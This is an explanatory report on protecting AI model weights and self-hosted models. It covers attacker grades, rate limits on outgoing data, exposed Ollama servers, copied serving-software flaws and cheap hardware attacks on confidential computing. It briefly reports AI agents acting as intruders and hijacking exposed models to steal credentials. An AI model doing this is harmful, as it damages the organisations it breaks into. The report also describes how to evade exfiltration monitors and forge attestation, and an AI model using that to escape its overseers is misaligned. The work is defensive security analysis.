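The same intelligence agency can fall into either of RAND's top two attacker grades, OC4 and OC5, depending on how much it wants the weights. RAND estimates that the most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but OC5 covers only the handful of operations they care about most.

Each grade includes all the abilities of the grades below it, which makes the scale easy to use but a poor fit for insiders. RAND puts them in OC3 because defending against them costs about as much as defending against a syndicate. But a senior researcher with no hacking skills may have access to files that ten professional criminals would need months to reach. A threat model should therefore list access separately from resources.

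AI is also changing how much a small team can do. In September 2026, three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of Anthropic's Claude, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026). That is far fewer than the ten people in RAND's description of OC3. The break-in was part of a bug-hunting programme, according to Rao's *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (2026), and entering some of a company's systems falls well short of reaching its weights. AI agents have also been the intruders themselves, as at the model-hosting company Hugging Face in 2026. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) links that incident to OpenAI's models.

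### How the chance of success depends on the attacker

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, in nine categories. Four categories cover ordinary hacking: running unauthorised code, stealing credentials, breaking the access controls and going around them. The others are attacks specific to AI, access to isolated or protected networks, physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, such as bribery. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against real systems of some kind.

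For each route, the experts estimated the chance that one operation of each grade would succeed against one target. Three of the routes show how much the grade can matter:

| Route | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving staff (social engineering) | 40–60% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
| Finding and exploiting a software flaw unknown to its maker (a zero-day) | Up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | Over 80% | Over 80% |
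| Getting the attacker's own candidate hired | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | Up to 20% | 40–60% | Over 80% |

Almost any attacker can succeed by deceiving staff, so every company has to defend against it. Planting an employee takes patience and a convincing false history, and RAND's experts thought only states were likely to manage it. It is one of nine routes that RAND's table puts in the lowest band for the first three grades of attacker but in a higher band for at least one of the top two (nine is my count; RAND's text says eight). A company that has prepared only for criminals may have no defence against any of these routes.

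RAND counts an attack as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain, so these percentages are not the chance of stealing a model. RAND also assumes the victim is an average technology company with basic security, and a leading laboratory should do better. The estimates for states are the least certain, because the experts disagreed more about them and most state operations never become public. RAND warns that this secrecy probably makes its estimates too low.

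The number of routes helps the attacker. Suppose a company has reduced the chance of success on each of ten independent routes to 10%. An attacker who tries all ten still has a

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

chance that at least one will work. Spending more on locks does not make up for a careless supplier.

### Five levels of security

RAND (2024) defines five security levels (SL), each meant to stop most operations of the matching grade. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it:

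- SL1 is ordinary good practice, such as access logs and a second proof of identity at login.
- SL2 applies good practice throughout the organisation and keeps weights on servers only, never on laptops. It does not cover insiders.
- SL3 lets authorised staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive operations need more than one person's approval, and an expert outside red team tests the system, including against insiders.
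- SL4 uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave the place where the weights are stored. It also protects the weights while the model is running, through a technique called confidential computing, in which the processor shields data even from the rest of the machine.
- SL5 stores the weights on a completely isolated network, except for copies in production use, and supervises everyone who enters.

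RAND also asks for two independent security layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker had a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them would be 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. These figures hold only if the layers are independent. Anthropic's biological classifiers and their alerts were not, because one flag turned off both. A single administrator account that controls several layers creates the same problem.

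The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some also said the weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, but others considered such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

### What changes when the weights are gone

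The weights contain most of the value of an expensive training run. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids these costs. To run the model, the thief needs only enough computers and a description of its architecture, some of which the weights may reveal.

A stolen copy of the weights has none of the safeguards that sit outside them, such as safeguard classifiers, account bans and logs that the developer can read. It initially keeps the model's trained refusals, but *AI Security Priorities* (2026) warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the unrestricted model widely.

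The developer also cannot withdraw access to stolen weights. Anthropic could cut off the contractors who had obtained an API key and suspend Fable 5 for every user, but neither step would have affected a stolen copy. Because the developer still has its own copy, it may not discover the theft for a long time.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the exact model, whereas a company that copies a model through its API gets only an imitation. The stolen model becomes outdated, and running it for many users takes a lot of computing power, but a state can afford the computers and may need the model for only a few tasks.

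To estimate what a thief could do with a stolen model, a red team has to test the weights alone, with every outside safeguard turned off and the trained refusals removed. Tests of the hosted product's classifiers are useless for this estimate.

### How long it takes to move a terabyte

Leading models are large files. RAND assumes that they take up terabytes, which is one reason a company can hope to notice a theft. The time needed to send out the weights is

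time = size / rate.

A terabyte is a million megabytes, so at 1 MB per second it takes a million seconds, or about 11.6 days. The chance of noticing depends on this time. Suppose the company has a 10% chance each day of spotting the transfer:

| Outgoing rate | Time to send one terabyte | Chance of noticing before it finishes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 MB per second | 2.8 hours | 1% |
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 70% |
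| 0.01 MB per second | 3.2 years | Almost 100% |

A limit of 1 MB per second gives the defender more time, which helps only if someone is watching the traffic. The limit will not by itself stop a persistent adversary, who may already have been in the network for a year.

The attacker can also shorten the transfer. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the file a quarter of the size, with some loss of quality, and cuts the transfer time from 11.6 days to about three. Sending parts of the file through four exits, each with its own 1 MB limit, divides the time by four again. The limit therefore has to cover the total from all exits. Hardware should enforce it, because an intruder who controls the software could raise a software limit.

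The experts RAND interviewed argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. How effective and disruptive the limits are probably depends partly on where they are set.

A tight limit on outgoing data is fairly practical for servers that only answer customers, because text takes up little space. At about four bytes per token, a service that writes a million tokens per second sends out only 4 MB per second. An intruder who could hide data in 1% of that traffic would need about 289 days to send a terabyte. A tight limit is harder to apply in research, because staff often have to move whole models between data centres, and a limit that makes a thief wait 11.6 days would make staff wait just as long.

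Even with a strict limit on outgoing data, someone could carry out a disk, or copy the weights from a backup or another data centre with weaker protection. An intruder could also alter the model, or run it on the company's own computers and send out only the answers.

### Secrets that are small enough to remember

Some of a laboratory's most valuable secrets are very small files. A 10-kilobyte description of a better training method would pass through a limit of 1 MB per second in a hundredth of a second, and an engineer could memorize the main idea and leave with it.

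In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to these secrets. They call them algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. They identify 44 routes in nine categories and define five insight security levels for the same five grades of attacker. RAND notes in the full report that insights are far harder to contain than weights because they are in code, documents, messages and people's memories. Someone can leak one in a short conversation or by letting a visitor see a screen.

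Their main recommendation is compartmentalisation, which means giving each person only the parts of an insight they need, so that few people or systems hold all of it. At the lower levels this resembles ordinary business confidentiality. The top two levels could require isolated buildings, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication. Compartmentalisation could also harm research, because a researcher who doesn't know what another team has tried may repeat its mistakes.

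A recording device like the one found at OpenAI could capture secrets of this kind, including some that have nothing to do with training. In December 2026, the US government disclosed that AI laboratories had made discoveries that could threaten widely used encryption. A foreign intelligence service might want a few pages describing those discoveries more than it wants a model.

### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

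On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported on security assessments of OpenAI and Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* (2026) says the assessments found that neither company was sufficiently protected against sophisticated state-backed attacks. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the matter put both companies at or just below SL3. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Reuters could not independently verify the Financial Times report.

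Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. This is a reasonable objection to the exact grade, because much of SL3 concerns things outsiders can't see, such as how staff access the weights and who approves that access. An outside assessor can easily miss protections, but can miss weaknesses just as easily, so the actual level could be higher or lower.

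Anthropic itself says it could not be relied on to keep out a determined state, so the objection has little bearing on that question. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic describes sophisticated insiders and state attackers with novel chains of zero-days as out of scope for its current protections. It adds that no leading developer, including Anthropic, meets the higher standard needed to stop them.

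Anthropic's ASL-3 standard is easily confused with RAND's SL3. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the list of attackers ASL-3 covers: criminal groups, hacktivists, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. SL3 also covers insiders with a lot of access, such as senior researchers. If Anthropic counts some of these people as "sophisticated insiders", whom ASL-3 excludes, it could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. The reported grade would then be consistent with Anthropic's account.

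Anthropic lists ten controls that protect its weights. According to rud.is, these include limits on outgoing bandwidth, two-person approval for access, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. RAND requires bandwidth limits only from SL4, but a single advanced control does not raise a company's level if an attacker can take another route. Anthropic also redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls, without identifying which six. The redaction makes sense because the caveats would help an attacker, but it prevents readers from judging how well the controls work.

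Anthropic expects weight theft to become harder to prevent. It is adding computing power from more providers, some with weaker security than others, and attackers' abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as Anthropic makes it more difficult and expensive to copy its models through the API.

Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, that laboratories were hiring from American intelligence agencies. RAND lists experience of dealing with intelligence agencies among its requirements for testing at SL4, so this hiring is sensible, though it does not by itself change how a data centre works. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the laboratories could do much more and that the government should require it.

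### Could a laboratory reach level 5?

In 2024, RAND wrote that "Achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It thought that standard products could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state, and that a company would probably need help from the national security community. Disconnecting the network helps but doesn't remove the risk. RAND's experts estimated that an OC4 operation would have a 20–40% chance of getting digital access to an isolated network, and an OC5 operation a 60–80% chance.

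In March 2026, the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from AI laboratories, government specialists and data centre operators, released a first draft of a standard for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims to make this level possible by 2028 or 2029, so that a laboratory could switch to it within six months of deciding to. It concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as new buildings and chips.

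The design keeps research and training on a network with no outside connections. Inside it, the weights stay in smaller "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where computers run only tested code with an approved signature. A physical limit on outgoing data should keep the weights inside even if every other defence fails. Staff would move larger files on encrypted disks, and nobody would work alone in the most sensitive areas.

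These rules could slow research considerably. Large training runs can spread over several data centres that exchange updates constantly. Thiergart and colleagues concede that such training may be infeasible under their limit, and they speculatively suggest carrying the updates between sites on disks once a day instead. Signing code also causes delays. If a researcher who tries a new version of a program every half hour has to wait two more hours each time for tests and a signature, they can try only a fifth as many versions. The draft limits this problem by letting some experiments run outside the enclaves, but any work that needs direct access to the weights has to follow the strict rules.

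These drawbacks may become easier to accept if laboratories start using their best models mainly for their own research. Thiergart and colleagues design for a company close to automating AI research, where a model is worth more inside the laboratory than as a product. Such a company could disconnect the model from the internet without losing most of its value, whereas a company that depends on a public chatbot has to keep the model within its customers' reach.

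SL5 may already be achievable for some uses. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) argues that organisations can now build such data centres with proven technology. They would run finished models on fixed software, limit network connections and physical access, and use data diodes, devices that let information through in only one direction. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, not for general use.

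This is consistent with RAND's 2024 verdict, because running a finished model in a special building is much easier than protecting a laboratory that changes its models and code every day. SL5 therefore seems plausible for a few sensitive uses but unproven for a whole AI company. Even the case for those few uses rests on engineering arguments, since RAND is still urging others to begin detailed designs and prototypes.

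Several obstacles are outside a company's control. The draft standard notes that current AI chips lack some of the protections it requires and that new hardware features take years to develop. It also leaves open whether private vetting can identify a foreign agent without the government's help. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) reports that Rosen wants the government to share classified threat assessments and expertise. An essay published by IFP, an American think tank, goes further and proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

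Competition is another obstacle. A laboratory that slows its research for security may lose ground to rivals that don't, and it bears the full cost of preventing a theft that would harm many other people. This is the best argument for Neuberger's view that the government should require more security. But a requirement written too early could force companies to buy expensive protections that experts still disagree about. It would make sense to begin with SL3, where experts agree more and the measures are cheaper, while starting work on the buildings and chips that take years.

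### How to imitate a state

Red teams don't have a thousand people and a billion dollars, but they can skip some of the work by starting with access that a state would eventually gain. Testers can begin with an employee's laptop, a supplier's account or a program already running inside the network and see how far they get, without first spending months looking for a zero-day. This tests whether the inner defences work, but not how likely an attacker is to reach them.

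The team can use a file of random data as the target, with the same size and protections as the real weights. The team tries to send the file out at several speeds and records how much has left before anyone responds. The slow attempts matter most, because an alarm set for sudden bursts may miss a transfer that lasts for months. The team should also list every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at cloud providers, and repeat the test from the one with the weakest protection.

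For SL3, RAND advises giving an expert outside team substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. For SL4, it also advises regular automated and manual attempts to steal the weights. It is realistic to give testers this much knowledge because a state may have spent longer studying the system than the people who built it.

### Threat model: a state-backed intruder

- Goal: a copy of the weights, or the research methods behind them. Some states may also want to sabotage a rival's model.
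- Knowledge: software flaws that nobody else has found, and details of the company's staff, suppliers and defences. The company should assume that the intruder knows its systems well.
- Access: none at first, then whatever the intruder can gain through software, people, suppliers or buildings. A thief with the weights has white-box access and write access to the copy, but not to the model that customers use.
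- Resources: up to about 100 people and $10 million for a standard operation, and up to about 1,000 people and $1 billion for a top priority.
- What the defender can see and undo: monitoring can reveal unusual logins and transfers, provided that the intruder hasn't altered the logs. The company can remove an intruder and replace stolen credentials, but it cannot recall a copy of the weights, update it or see how anyone uses it.

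## Models on an organisation's own servers: exposed Ollama hosts and flaws in serving software

Many organisations hold records that they don't want an AI company to see. A hospital, for example, might download an open-weight model and run it on its own servers instead of sending patients' details to a hosted model. Many people assume that this is safer.

Running the model on its own servers removes some risks for the hospital. A provider can't read, store or lose its prompts. Other customers don't share the machine, so they can't time its replies to find out what the hospital has sent. The hospital no longer depends on a provider's staff, and a provider can't withdraw the model overnight, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

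The hospital also takes over the provider's work. It has to install security updates, decide who can log in, and keep and read logs. It also has to replace the provider's safeguard classifiers, usage limits and abuse teams, or do without them. Whether the hospital ends up safer depends on how well it does this work.

### Ollama servers that anyone can use

Ollama is a free program for downloading and running open-weight models. By default, it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its API requires no login. An owner can change one setting to make it accept connections from other computers. Unless a firewall blocks outside connections, anyone on the internet can then use the models, copy them or load new ones.

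Owners can also open a server by accident. *Offene Ollama-Server tragen oft fremde Spuren* ("Open Ollama servers often carry strangers' traces"; Cornelißen, 2026) describes how this can happen with Docker, a tool for packaging software. Ollama's own Docker example makes the server reachable from other machines, and Docker routes the traffic around ufw, a common Linux firewall, so the server can stay open even after an administrator blocks the port in ufw.

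SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026, counted exposed Ollama hosts. Over 293 days, the company's research team, SentinelLABS, and Censys, a company that scans the internet, recorded 7.23 million sightings of Ollama on 175,108 hosts in 130 countries.

Far fewer hosts were open at any one time. About 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 hosts (13%) appeared more than 100 times and accounted for nearly 76% of the sightings. Home internet addresses change, so if the survey identified hosts by address, it may have counted some machines more than once.

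Other counts vary with the method. In February 2026, LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* reported 12,269 servers without authentication. Censys' *Ollama Drama* found about 10,600 public hosts in a snapshot, but only 1,500 answered at least one of two test prompts. In the latest count, on 10 November 2026, the security company Rapid7 found 7,675 open servers, according to Cornelißen. Rapid7's scan was a snapshot, while SentinelOne's total of 175,108 built up over months, so the lower figure doesn't mean that owners have closed most of those servers.

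Exposed AI software in general is becoming more common. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* that Censys found 164,088 internet addresses running any of 44 AI-related products in October 2025 and 267,915 in July 2026.

These counts show that leaving a server exposed is a common mistake, but not that a typical organisation makes it. Scanners cannot see servers that their owners have properly closed, so the share of self-hosted models that is exposed cannot be worked out from these counts.

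### Who uses other people's models

SentinelOne expects criminals to use open servers for spam, phishing and disinformation, because the owner pays for the electricity and nobody bans the user. Servers in homes are also useful for disguising traffic, since websites tend to trust home IP addresses. If a server can search an organisation's documents, a stranger may be able to find passwords or API keys in them just by asking.

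More than 48% of the hosts in the survey advertised tool calling, which SentinelOne considers the most serious risk. This figure probably overstates the danger, because Ollama reports whether a model can request a tool, but a separate application has to carry out the request. A stranger who contacts Ollama directly reaches the model, but not necessarily the application or its database, so the survey doesn't establish how many servers would let a stranger act on other systems.

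Rapid7 found better evidence that strangers are already using these servers. It examined the list of installed models on each server, which changes when somebody loads or creates one, and found signs of strangers on 4,209 of the 7,675 servers (54.8%). On 1,817 servers, somebody had loaded models from a bare internet address, which lets whoever runs that address see that the server accepts outside commands. The lists on 55 servers contained paths to password files and other secrets, which show what the attackers wanted but not whether they got it. Some of the signs dated from June, so nobody had removed them in five months.

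*What we learned running an LLM Honeypot network* (Lenhard, 2026) describes 14 decoy servers that imitated misconfigured AI software. The first malicious request came within five hours, and over four weeks the decoys received 426,832 requests from 11,312 addresses. Only about 6% of the addresses sent requests for a model to generate text, while roughly three quarters of all requests were attempts to find out which models and software versions were present. Lenhard's company sells fraud detection, so it has an interest in showing that the threat is large, but these results suggest that scanning is much more common than use.

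*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that takes over exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. Other attackers resell access, and SecurityWeek mentions an operation that hijacked and made money from more than 30 models. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes attacks on gateways, which are programs that pass an organisation's requests to several models. A gateway often stores the API keys for all of these models, so one break-in can expose every account.

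A self-hosted server can also send data to a provider. Rapid7 found that 79% of the open servers listed at least one model that runs in Ollama's cloud. Prompts to such a model are sent to Ollama, and if the server's owner has signed in, a stranger may be able to use the owner's account. Rapid7 sent no prompts, so it doesn't know how many owners had signed in.

### Each owner has to install the fix

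ThaiCERT warned in *Critical Vulnerability in Ollama May Expose Over 300,000 Publicly Accessible Instances* (May 2026) of a flaw that could let a stranger read parts of a server's memory without logging in. The figure of 300,000 comes from the security company Cyera and is far higher than the counts from scans. Version 0.17.1 of Ollama fixed the flaw, but servers that have not been updated remain vulnerable.

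Many owners don't keep up with updates. The most widely exposed product in the Censys data was n8n, which connects AI agents to other services and stores the credentials for them. Of the n8n servers that reported a version, 76.1% ran a version with at least one critical vulnerability. Sabin (2026), in *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*, notes that this doesn't prove attackers could exploit those particular servers.

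Censys also tracked Jenkins, an older program that many companies run themselves. Owners of exposed Jenkins servers upgraded at a rate of 5% to 9% a month, and news of a vulnerability made little difference. If Ollama's owners upgraded at 7% a month, the share still running a flawed version after six months would be

0.93^6 ≈ 65%.

### ShadowMQ: one flaw in several products

Large organisations often use serving software built for heavier traffic than Ollama is. This software can divide the work among several programs or machines that send each other messages. In November 2025, Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* described a serious flaw in how several of these products handled those messages.

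The products used a messaging library called ZeroMQ without checking who had sent a message. They then unpacked the message with pickle, a Python format that can run code during unpacking. Anyone who could reach the right network port could therefore run a program on the server. Oligo Security found nearly the same code in product after product:

| Product | Maker | Date of fix | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
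| Llama Stack | Meta | October 2024 | A format for plain data replaced pickle |
| vLLM | An open-source project | May 2025 | A safe new engine became the default |
| TensorRT-LLM | Nvidia | May 2025 | The software now checks that messages are genuine |
| Max Server | Modular | June 2025 | A safer format replaced pickle |
| SGLang | An open-source project | Incomplete in November 2025 | Partial fixes |
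| Sarathi-Serve | Microsoft, for research | None by November 2025 | Nothing |

Developers had copied the flaw along with useful code. The vulnerable file in SGLang began with a note that it was adapted from vLLM, and Max Server borrowed code from both. Oligo Security attributes this to AI developers competing on speed, which makes it normal to reuse another project's fast code, rather than to carelessness.

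A developer who copies a file doesn't automatically receive later corrections to the original, so the fixes reached these products at different times. Meta repaired Llama Stack seven months before vLLM and Nvidia repaired their products, and SGLang still had only partial fixes six months after that.

Organisations also had trouble judging how urgent the problem was. The Hacker News (2025) gives two severity scores for the Llama Stack flaw, 6.3 and 9.3 out of 10. The remaining problems in SGLang and Sarathi-Serve had no number in the public list of vulnerabilities, so a scanner that checks software versions against that list would have missed them.

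An attacker could use the flaw to run code across the cluster, move to other internal systems, steal model data or secrets, and mine cryptocurrency. The attacker would not need a jailbreak or even a prompt. Because the serving software loads the weights and processes every prompt, an outsider who controls it can also gain white-box and write access.

Oligo Security found thousands of ZeroMQ connections open to the public internet, some of them clearly on working AI servers. If a server's connection is not exposed this way, an attacker would first need access to the internal network, for example through an employee's infected laptop.

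Hosted models are exposed to the same kind of flaw, because providers use the same software. SGLang's list of adopters included xAI, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. But a large provider has staff who can find and fix such a flaw quickly, while a hospital may have one administrator with many other duties. Running a model on one's own servers is probably safer for an organisation that has a capable security team and keeps the server off the internet. An organisation with neither safeguard is probably better off using a reputable hosted service, unless the law or the sensitivity of the data rules it out.

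### When the vendor has to keep the customer out

With an open-weight model, nobody needs to hide the weights from the organisation that runs them. But if a bank wants to run a closed model in its own building, the vendor has to put the weights on a machine the bank owns without letting the bank copy them.

The usual answer is confidential computing: the weights stay in a trusted execution environment, also called a hardware enclave, which is meant to shut out even the machine's administrator. The weights could reach the bank like this:

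1. The vendor sends the weights in encrypted form.
2. The bank's server starts a protected virtual machine. The processor encrypts its memory, so the bank's administrator sees only scrambled data.
3. The processor produces a report that identifies the software inside the virtual machine, and signs it with a key that the processor's maker vouches for. This is called remote attestation.
4. The vendor checks the signature and the software, and sends the decryption key only if both are right.
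5. The virtual machine decrypts the weights and answers the bank's prompts.

This works only if the bank cannot read the protected memory and cannot forge the report. In 2025, researchers showed that a person with physical access to the server could do both.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) describe an attack using a device they built, which sits between the processor and its memory and records the data passing between them. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but theirs cost less than $1,000, used second-hand parts, and required only tweezers and simple soldering.

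The data the researchers recorded was encrypted deterministically, so the same data in the same place always produced the same ciphertext. They used these repetitions to work out an Intel processor's secret attestation key. The machine was fully up to date, and Intel's system rated it as trusted. They could then use the key to sign false attestation reports for software that had no protection.

They also passed Nvidia's attestation check by presenting a report from a different computer while running the work on an unprotected graphics processor. One application they broke this way was a front end for a language model. They didn't try to steal a vendor's weights, but a vendor that accepted a forged report would send its decryption key to the attacker.

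A second attack, from September 2026, is cheaper and harder to notice. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built a small circuit board from $159 of parts, excluding labour and development, and published the design. Someone can install the board in minutes, and the rest of the attack happens in software. The board stops some new data from reaching the memory, so the processor reads old data instead. It cannot detect that the data is out of date, because the data still decrypts correctly. On Intel's system, the researchers could forge attestation and, in its default mode, read a victim's memory in unencrypted form. On a bank's server, that memory would include the model's weights.

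These attacks are unlikely to get a quick fix. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigation, because its protection does not cover physical attacks.

The processor makers expect whoever runs the data centre to guard the machines. That is reasonable when a bank rents a server from a large cloud company, since an attacker would have to get past the company's guards. But when the server is in the bank's own building, the guards work for the bank, which is the party the vendor wants to keep out.

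Chuang and colleagues describe a defence that would check that a processor is in a secure cloud data centre, but this doesn't help a vendor whose customer wants the model on its own premises. They also describe one that would release secrets only to particular processors in places known to be secure. A vendor could adapt this by supplying the server in a sealed cabinet that detects tampering and having the vendor's staff do the repairs, but the customer would then give up some of the control it wanted.

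A customer may not need physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's system that lets whoever controls the host machine read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports. The bank's administrators have that control by default. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to recover data from protected AMD machines. AMD claims to protect against software attacks like these, though not against physical ones, and it issued a catalogue number for the *SKYFALL* flaw.

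Attestation can also fail without a forged report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes an attack in which a client checks a genuine protected server, but an attacker silently redirects the connection to a compromised one. Researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. A vendor that sends a decryption key over such a connection could likewise send it to a compromised server.

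Enclaves are still useful because these attacks take considerable skill, whereas copying a file from an ordinary disk takes none. A bank caught with a device on its memory bus would also struggle to claim it was an accident. Enclaves offer some protection against a curious employee, but much less against a customer determined to get the weights. RAND includes confidential computing among the measures for its fourth security level, yet the parts for either physical attack cost no more than $1,000, the budget of the weakest attacker RAND considers. A vendor should therefore install on customers' sites only models whose theft it could tolerate.

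### What testers need besides prompts

A prompt-only test of the hospital's chatbot would find none of the Ollama or ShadowMQ problems, because the chatbot could refuse every harmful request while its server accepted commands from anyone.

The team should first try to reach the server from different **network positions**: the public internet, an ordinary employee's computer, and a machine next to the serving software. Each can expose different ports. Cornelißen recommends testing from a separate network, such as a mobile connection, and checking other ports, domains and tunnels as well as the standard address. More than a quarter of the Ollama servers in the Censys snapshot were not on the default port.

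The safeguards may cover only some routes to the model, as on Anthropic's feedback platforms, so the team should send the same forbidden request both through the chat application and directly to the model server.

Testers need to try the server without credentials and with those of an ordinary user, the application that calls the model, and an administrator. With the application's credentials, for example, a tester can find out whether someone who breaks into the chatbot could also replace its model or read other departments' documents.

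A review of the configuration can find problems before an attacker does. The team compares the installed models with those the organisation meant to install, looks for unpatched software, and checks whether the server can load files from unknown addresses. It should also look for code copied from products with known flaws, because a version scanner won't find it. A clean list of models doesn't prove that nobody has broken in, since an intruder can delete entries.

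To test a closed model at a customer's site, the vendor's testers should have full administrator rights and time alone with the hardware. They should then try to obtain the decryption key with a false report.

### Threat model: an intruder on a self-hosted server and a customer after the weights

- Goal: the intruder wants free computing power, the organisation's data or a way into its other systems. The customer wants a copy of the vendor's weights.
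- Knowledge: the intruder needs public documentation and lists of known flaws. The customer also knows the machine and can study it for as long as the contract lasts.
- Access: an open server gives the intruder at least black-box access without a login, often with the power to add models. A flaw in the serving software can add the weights and write access. The customer starts with administrator rights and physical possession.
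- Resources: scanning the internet costs little, and software can do most of the work. The parts for a physical attack on an enclave cost between $159 and $1,000, but the attacker also needs skill.
- What the defender can see and undo: the organisation sees only what it chose to log, and it has to rebuild a compromised server itself. The vendor sees an attestation report that may be false. It can refuse to send further keys, but it cannot recall weights that the customer has already decrypted.

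## Models on phones and laptops: attackers who hold the device

A laptop's owner may only have to open a folder to copy a model stored on it, while a bank that wants to copy a vendor's model from its own server may have to attach a device to the memory. Google's Chrome browser downloads the language model Gemini Nano to many desktop computers, and an Engadget reporter found the file in Chrome's folder on a Mac (*Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges*). Apple hides its own model better, but that model also runs on hardware that Apple's customers own.

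### What sits on the device

Apple's on-device model has about three billion parameters and handles simple tasks. Harder tasks go to larger models on Apple's servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute, according to *Evaluating Apple Intelligence's Writing Tools for Privacy* (2025). At first only Apple's own apps could use the on-device model. Apple opened it to other developers in 2025, as CyCraft's *A First Look* explains.

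Those apps never access the model directly. *Rotten Apples*, a test by RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, describes how the operating system checks an app's prompt with one filter, runs the model, and checks the answer with another. If either filter blocks the text, the app gets an error. As far as the testers knew, neither users nor apps could read the weights.

On Android, a system service called AICore shares Gemini Nano among approved apps and isolates it from them, according to *Exploiting PendingIntent Provenance Confusion to Spoof Android SDK Authentication* (2026). In Chrome, by contrast, any web page has been able to send prompts to the model since version 148, and the model answers without contacting a server. TweakTown's *Google Chrome silently downloads a 4GB AI model on your PC* reported that if the owner deletes the model file without also turning the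 feature off, Chrome downloads it again.

Apple updates the models on its devices in several ways. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026) covers the hundreds of small models that do jobs such as sorting text messages, not the language model. Some of these small models are in a sealed, read-only part of the operating system and change only when the owner installs a new version. The device checks the seal each time it starts. Other models arrive as separate downloads.

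### Three attackers who are easy to confuse

"An attacker with the device" can mean three quite different people or programs:

| Attacker | Wants | Access to the model | Access to the owner's data |
|---|---|---|---|
| The owner | The weights, or a model without its limits | Whatever the device fails to hide, for years | Has it already |
| A malicious app or web page | The owner's data | Prompts and answers, but usually not the weights | Only what the system or another app passes on |
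| A thief or repairer | The owner's data, or a hidden change to the device | Could get the same model by buying a device | Little if the device is locked and encrypted, nearly everything if it is unlocked |

A device's owner has extracted a model from it at least once, when someone copied Gemini Nano out of a test version of Chrome and posted it publicly on Hugging Face as *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*.

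An owner who alters a model usually affects only their own device. The change matters more when the model checks the owner, as when a bank's app uses one to confirm that a live person is in front of the camera, or when it protects people from harmful content. In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) extracted the model that an Android service uses to detect sensitive images and manipulated it so that it no longer detected them.

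Altering Apple's models is harder. Agyemang and colleagues changed 16 bytes in a small model that helps to choose suggestions, reversing its prediction for seven of eight test inputs. The system loaded the altered file without checking it. But they did this on a jailbroken virtual iPhone, one with its built-in restrictions removed, and restarting it restored the original behaviour. Someone who also controls the startup process could probably make such a change survive a restart.

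A malicious app or web page can prompt the model, but prompting alone doesn't give it the owner's messages. To get those, it needs a flaw in the system or another app that already has the data. *Living off the Local Model* (Fleshman and Lucas, 2026) cites a flaw that let a browser extension with basic permissions take over Chrome's Gemini panel and reach the camera, the microphone and local files. An attack on the operating system kernel is worse because it can expose both the weights and the user's data while the model is running (*FlexServe*, 2026).

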